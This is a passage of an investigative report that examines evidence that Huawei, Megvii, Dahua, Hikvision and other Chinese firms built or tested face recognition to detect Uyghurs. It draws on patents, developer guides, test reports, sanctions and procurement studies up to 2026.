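He was apparently not the first employee to find Huawei's explanations inadequate. The BBC heard that Western staff had asked head office in about 2019 for details of the company's work for the authorities in Xinjiang, and felt they never got a satisfactory answer. One of them said companies are often wary of discussing sensitive matters with staff. That same year, 13 British MPs published a letter raising concerns that Huawei was "facilitating a programme of ethnic repression".

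Some headlines paired Zwicky's departure with that of Edward Brewster, Huawei's communications director in the UK, who announced on the same day that he was leaving. There is no evidence that the Uyghur alarm played a part in his decision. Brewster was moving to New Zealand with his family and did not mention the alarm in his announcement. *Two Huawei comms chiefs resign in Europe* (Harrington, 2020) quotes him defending the company and criticising the British government's decision in July to remove Huawei equipment from 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027.

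### Politicians and the Chinese press

By 17 December IPVM had collected reactions from seven politicians. Four were Republicans in the US Congress, one was a Canadian Conservative MP and one a British Conservative MP. The seventh, the French member of the European Parliament Raphaël Glucksmann, asked on Twitter whether this didn't bother people in France. Senator John Thune called the news "chilling". Senator Ben Sasse called Huawei "genocidal maniacs" and said it was working to send Uyghurs to "torture camps", a claim that goes far beyond what a test report with no named customer can support. He also threatened consequences for countries that did business with Huawei, but the reactions IPVM quoted included no new laws or sanctions.

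In an editorial, the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times accused Griezmann and the West of hypocrisy. According to Biometric Update, it argued that the American chipmakers Intel and Nvidia were as guilty as Huawei, because some of the same face recognition systems used their chips. The argument has some force against anyone who blames Huawei merely for supplying hardware, but it does not address the test, since there is no evidence that Nvidia checked whether a Uyghur alarm worked. On 8 December, the day the Huawei story broke, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Jim McGovern had already written to the heads of Intel and Nvidia about an earlier New York Times report on surveillance in Xinjiang. They asked whether the companies knew how customers were using their technology, and what they did to keep it from contributing to human rights abuses.

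## Patents, further documents and sanctions after 2020

In December 2020 Huawei and Megvii denied making products that identify people by ethnic group. A month later IPVM published Chinese patent filings in which both companies, and several others, had described software that could do so. Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* dates the earliest filing to 2017.

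### Patents that name Uyghurs

Huawei filed its application with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, in July 2018, six months after the Megvii test. According to BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, the application describes using deep learning to identify features of pedestrians in street photographs or video. It addresses the problem that software may be less accurate when one person is sitting and another standing. The applicants listed "race (Han, Uighur)" among the attributes a user might look for. Healy describes the same application as a system that returns one of two results, Han or Uyghur, which makes ethnicity sound more central to the invention than the BBC's account does.

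Megvii's June 2019 patent application covers a way of relabelling wrongly tagged face images in a database. Its categories could include "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown". According to a line Healy also quotes, the system can "directly connect" to face recognition that the police have already built.

A patent applicant seeks exclusive rights over a method and has to explain it, but need not have built or sold anything that uses it. Lawyers often add examples to make those rights as broad as possible. Baidu, whose own filing mentioned ethnicity but not Uyghurs, told BBC News that notes in a patent application illustrate what a model is "rather than representing the expected implementation of the invention".

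That defence works fairly well for Huawei. Its method of handling posture would be the same without any mention of race. The choice of these two groups as an example is harder to explain, given that China officially recognises 55 minorities. The same pair appears in police tenders, including the one from Gansu in January 2018.

The defence is weaker for Megvii. Developers train classifiers on labelled faces, so correcting wrong labels is close to building a classifier, and such a method would be most useful to a company that already had faces tagged as Uyghur. The five categories also overlap oddly, since every Uyghur is "non-Han", and they look like two yes-or-no questions combined. One of those questions, "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur", is the field in the police ministry's 2017 draft standard. Healy quotes the same five categories, in the same order, from a patent that Megvii's competitor SenseTime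 filed in July 2019. One company could have copied the list from the other, or both from a third filing, but a shared customer requirement seems a more likely source.

Huawei told the BBC that identifying race "was never part of the research-and-development project" and should not have been in the patent application. It planned to ask China's patent office for permission to delete the reference. The deletion would not show whether anyone had trained the software to tell Han from Uyghurs.

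Megvii said that the language of its patent application was "open to misunderstanding" and that it would withdraw the application. It said it "has not developed and will not develop or sell" products that label people by race or ethnicity. Unlike Huawei, it also admitted that in the past it had "lacked appropriate control of our marketing, sales, and operations materials".

Poor control over materials could explain a careless sentence in a patent, but not an alarm that passed Huawei's test. The "has not developed" claim is therefore even harder to believe than Megvii's denial a month earlier. That denial could be read charitably to mean that Megvii had removed the function soon after January 2018, but the patent shows that the company was still using "Uighur" as a category 17 months later.

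Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports that IPVM also found explicit references to detecting Uyghurs in another Megvii patent. Megvii said that patent predated the ethics code it adopted in mid-2019. SenseTime gave a similar excuse for its July 2019 filing, which included a search for "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard". It called the references "regrettable" and said it had begun to develop its ethics code in mid-2019, which was about when it filed the patent.

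### Whether police buyers require it

In their replies, the companies described what they intended and what they would permit. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told BBC News that any company selling video surveillance to the Chinese police has to meet the police's requirements, including "the capacity for ethnicity detection". She wanted the companies to stop selling to the police and to stop maintaining what they had already sold them. Charles Rollet of IPVM similarly told Asher-Schapiro that a face recognition company with police customers is "going to have this kind of Uighur-detecting analytics".

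The documents support a narrower claim, because the published police standard names no ethnic group and the draft that did may never have taken effect. IPVM had found 12 projects that required Uyghur analytics, a small number for a country with thousands of police forces. Healy cites another project, in Suqian in the eastern province of Jiangsu, where the buyer wanted software to analyse "age, ethnicity, gender, whether you wear glasses, or Uyghurs".

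Even if only a dozen buyers would reject a bid without the function, a company that wants police business has good reason to keep it ready, because it cannot know in advance which buyers they will be. This would explain why so many competitors wrote about the same two ethnic groups, and why Megvii might have listed the alarm among its "basic functions".

### Programmers' guides and a second alarm test

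Some of the other documents that IPVM collected are stronger evidence of a working product than a patent is. A programmers' guide lists the results that software will return, and a company has little reason to list one that its software cannot produce. Healy cites a July 2020 software kit from Tiandy, a large Chinese surveillance company, with a "race" function that could return "yellow", "black", "white" or "the Uyghurs". A guide from the cloud company Kingsoft included the options "Uyghur, non-Uyghur" and gave a confidence of 48.7% that a sample face was Uyghur. Alibaba's guide included a check for whether a face was Uyghur in a service for screening online content, so the demand extended beyond street cameras.

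The document most similar to the Huawei report comes from Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* describes what IPVM and the Los Angeles Times found on the company's product support site. An internal test report from March 2019 recorded that a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" had passed testing. Company documents from December 2019 and March 2020 referred to "real-time Uyghur warnings", and the December document concerned a policing system called Heart of City.

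Software cannot tell from a face whether somebody is local, so a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" would have to combine the ethnic label with other data, perhaps a register of residents or the place of issue of an identity card. Such a warning would also fit the complaint that police treat Uyghurs as suspicious simply for travelling. Dahua's documents reveal more about the purpose of the function than Huawei's, because they place the warnings in a product for the police. They do not show who used Megvii's alarm, but they make it much less plausible that the idea was peculiar to one company.

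### The test report as evidence

Healy presented the Huawei–Megvii document to the Uyghur Tribunal in his expert report of 20 August 2021. The document is the first item in his survey of companies that offered Uyghur detection, and he reproduces the page that shows the alarm. He writes that the two companies "worked together to test and validate" the alarms, but does not say that they sold them. He cites The New York Times for evidence that Chinese authorities were using such software.

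His testimony added context to the document, but not independent confirmation of it, because Healy works for IPVM, which had found it.

The US State Department's *2020 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* refers in its section on privacy to "December media reports" that Chinese companies had developed technology to help police identify minorities, especially Uyghurs. According to the department, the reporters had cited websites, company documents and programming language from "firms such as Huawei, Megvii, and Hikvision" about a "Uyghur alarm" that could alert police automatically. The department also noted Huawei's denial that its products were designed to identify ethnic groups.

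The department attributed all this to the press and did not claim to have checked it. A reader of its report could easily conclude that the three companies had developed one alarm together, though Hikvision had no known part in the 2018 test. In October 2021 IPVM updated its original article to mention the department's citation. IPVM's reporting, the tribunal testimony and the State Department's report all rest largely on the same file from Huawei's website, so they are not fully independent sources for the Uyghur alarm.

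### The investment ban on Megvii

On 16 December 2021 the US government acted on the allegation. In *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the Treasury Department announced that Americans could no longer buy or sell certain publicly traded securities connected with eight companies, including Megvii, its competitors Yitu and CloudWalk, and the drone maker DJI. All eight were already on the Entity List, but that had not restricted who could invest in them.

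The Commerce Department had not specified what Megvii did when it listed the company in 2019. The Treasury stated that Beijing Kuangshi Technology, which Megvii owns or controls, had created "customized software" for the surveillance of ethnic minorities. It wrote that one such program could pick out Uyghurs and automatically alert the authorities. A year earlier, Megvii had said that its products were "not designed or customized" to label ethnic groups.

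A Uyghur alarm was among the stated grounds for the ban. It is less certain that the Treasury learned of it from the Huawei document, because the announcement does not mention Huawei, IPVM or any test, and officials may have had their own intelligence. But the passage on Yitu describes technology that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs", a phrase Healy quotes from The New York Times' article of April 2019. If the Treasury took its description of Yitu from the press, it probably did the same for Megvii, most likely from the coverage of December 2020.

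The Treasury wrote that the alarms could go to "government authorities", but the test report does not specify who would receive them. The Treasury's claim is a reasonable guess about a product of this kind, but it gave no evidence for it. The Treasury also wrote that Megvii had exported face recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan, without suggesting that the exported versions could recognise ethnicity.

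The ban mattered most for Megvii's plans to raise money. Biometric Update reported in January 2021 that the company had filed to sell shares in Shanghai after its attempt in Hong Kong failed. Under the ban, American funds could not have bought those shares once they were trading.

### Huawei's investigation and Hikvision's review

Huawei promised in December 2020 to investigate the issues that The Washington Post raised, but there is no sign that it published the result. It did not mention the investigation in the statements on its patent that the BBC and Asher-Schapiro quoted a month later. IPVM asked for news of the investigation and kept updating its article until October 2021, but recorded no findings. Huawei may have finished the investigation and kept the result private, in which case outsiders still do not know who put the alarm on the list of functions to test, or how Huawei could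 be sure that no customer had used it.

Even when a review is completed, the public may learn little from it. In January 2019 Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to examine its contracts with the police in Xinjiang. The company published only one sentence of his conclusions, in its environmental and social report for 2020. According to that sentence, Hikvision had not entered into five projects in Xinjiang "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", had not knowingly committed any, and had not acted in "willful disregard".

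The rest became known in 2023 from a recording of a talk Prosper gave to Hikvision's business partners near Sydney. IPVM obtained the recording and shared it with Axios. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs*, Prosper said his team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them "line by line". He was most worried by a project in Moyu, a mostly Uyghur county in southern Xinjiang. Its contract, he said, named Uyghurs as a group to watch and covered religious sites. Healy adds that the contract required face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques.

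Prosper recalled telling Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company." He also told it that he did not think it was responsible, but that it had missed some warning signs. His published sentence is consistent with these statements because it deals only with intent and knowledge. However, the environmental and social report did not mention that Hikvision's own lawyer had called contract language about Uyghurs "a problem".

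Prosper also said that Hikvision built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government would use them, but Axios noted that he offered no evidence. IPVM's research suggests otherwise. Hikvision had contracts to build and operate police projects in Xinjiang for 11 to 21 years, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*.

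None of the contract language Prosper described is about software that recognises ethnicity. Police can order a company to watch Uyghurs with ordinary cameras outside mosques, and an ethnic label would add fairly little in Moyu, where most people are Uyghurs.

### The Chengmai contract

Hikvision said in 2020 that its products no longer offered minority recognition, and repeated this in July 2022. Five months later, the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million surveillance contract. The 85-page contract, which IPVM obtained and reported on in July 2023, specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration".

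The China Project first reported that Hikvision had won the contract, then corrected its report to say that the contract had gone to another company and the specification named Hikvision's products. A contractor or an official could therefore have pasted in an old product description that Hikvision no longer used. IPVM favored the simpler explanation that Hikvision could still supply the function. Hikvision did not reply to its questions. Rollet said the contract "raises concerns about whether Hikvision has ever actually phased out" the technology. The document supports that concern but does not prove what the contractor installed.

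Like Huawei's test system, the product ran on NVIDIA hardware, although US rules had banned sales to Hikvision since 2019. NVIDIA told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products".

Almost five years after Huawei's test, and two years after its exposure, a local government far from Xinjiang was still buying equipment with Uyghur detection in the specification. American sanctions and the companies' promises had evidently not removed this requirement from Chinese procurement.

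### Procurement records and new cameras

The largest recent study of such records is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a research group in Washington. Kondi examined government purchasing in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She found that police were the main buyers of surveillance equipment, that they were acquiring AI-based biometric technology, and that they bought mostly through Chinese distributors. Hikvision and Uniview remained major manufacturers of the equipment despite US sanctions.

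Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that C4ADS collected 346,298 records. It filtered them with 165 Chinese terms and flagged a record only if at least two appeared, because a single term such as "big data" could turn up in an order for school computers. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that this left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. C4ADS warned that agencies may not publish their most sensitive contracts, so the true number could be much higher.

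These figures cover digital surveillance in general. They do not show how many of the 368 contracts called for ethnicity recognition, and Kondi does not mention it in her summary of the findings. The only direct reference to it is one of the study's search terms, "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", which Tatlow and Feng list. This sounds very similar to the function Huawei tested, but covers all minorities rather than only Uyghurs. C4ADS chose terms in common use within the Chinese system, so the phrase had presumably appeared in an official document, but the list does not show how often, when or where.

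The study is also limited because C4ADS looked only at Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, while most of the known tenders for Uyghur recognition came from elsewhere in China. A similar search in Zhejiang, Fujian or Hainan would better test whether police still ask for Uyghur recognition.

Huawei still makes cameras for the police. *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Huawei and Hikvision now ship cameras with built-in vision and language models. The cameras can automatically raise an alert when a crowd forms, a car is driven erratically or somebody seems about to jump from a bridge. A police tender in the northern city of Datong lists Hikvision cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. The Decoder does not mention ethnicity among the attributes for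 either company's cameras.

With the latest Hikvision systems, an officer can also type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and receive the matching clips. The developers of earlier Uyghur detectors left traces of their work in test reports, guides and patents. A model that accepts free text might attempt a search for "Uyghur man with a beard" even if nobody had built a function for it, unless the manufacturer blocked such requests. The absence of a "Uyghur" label from a system's table of functions could therefore become weaker evidence that the system cannot search for Uyghurs. The Decoder gives no example of an officer searching by ethnicity, and the results might be poor.
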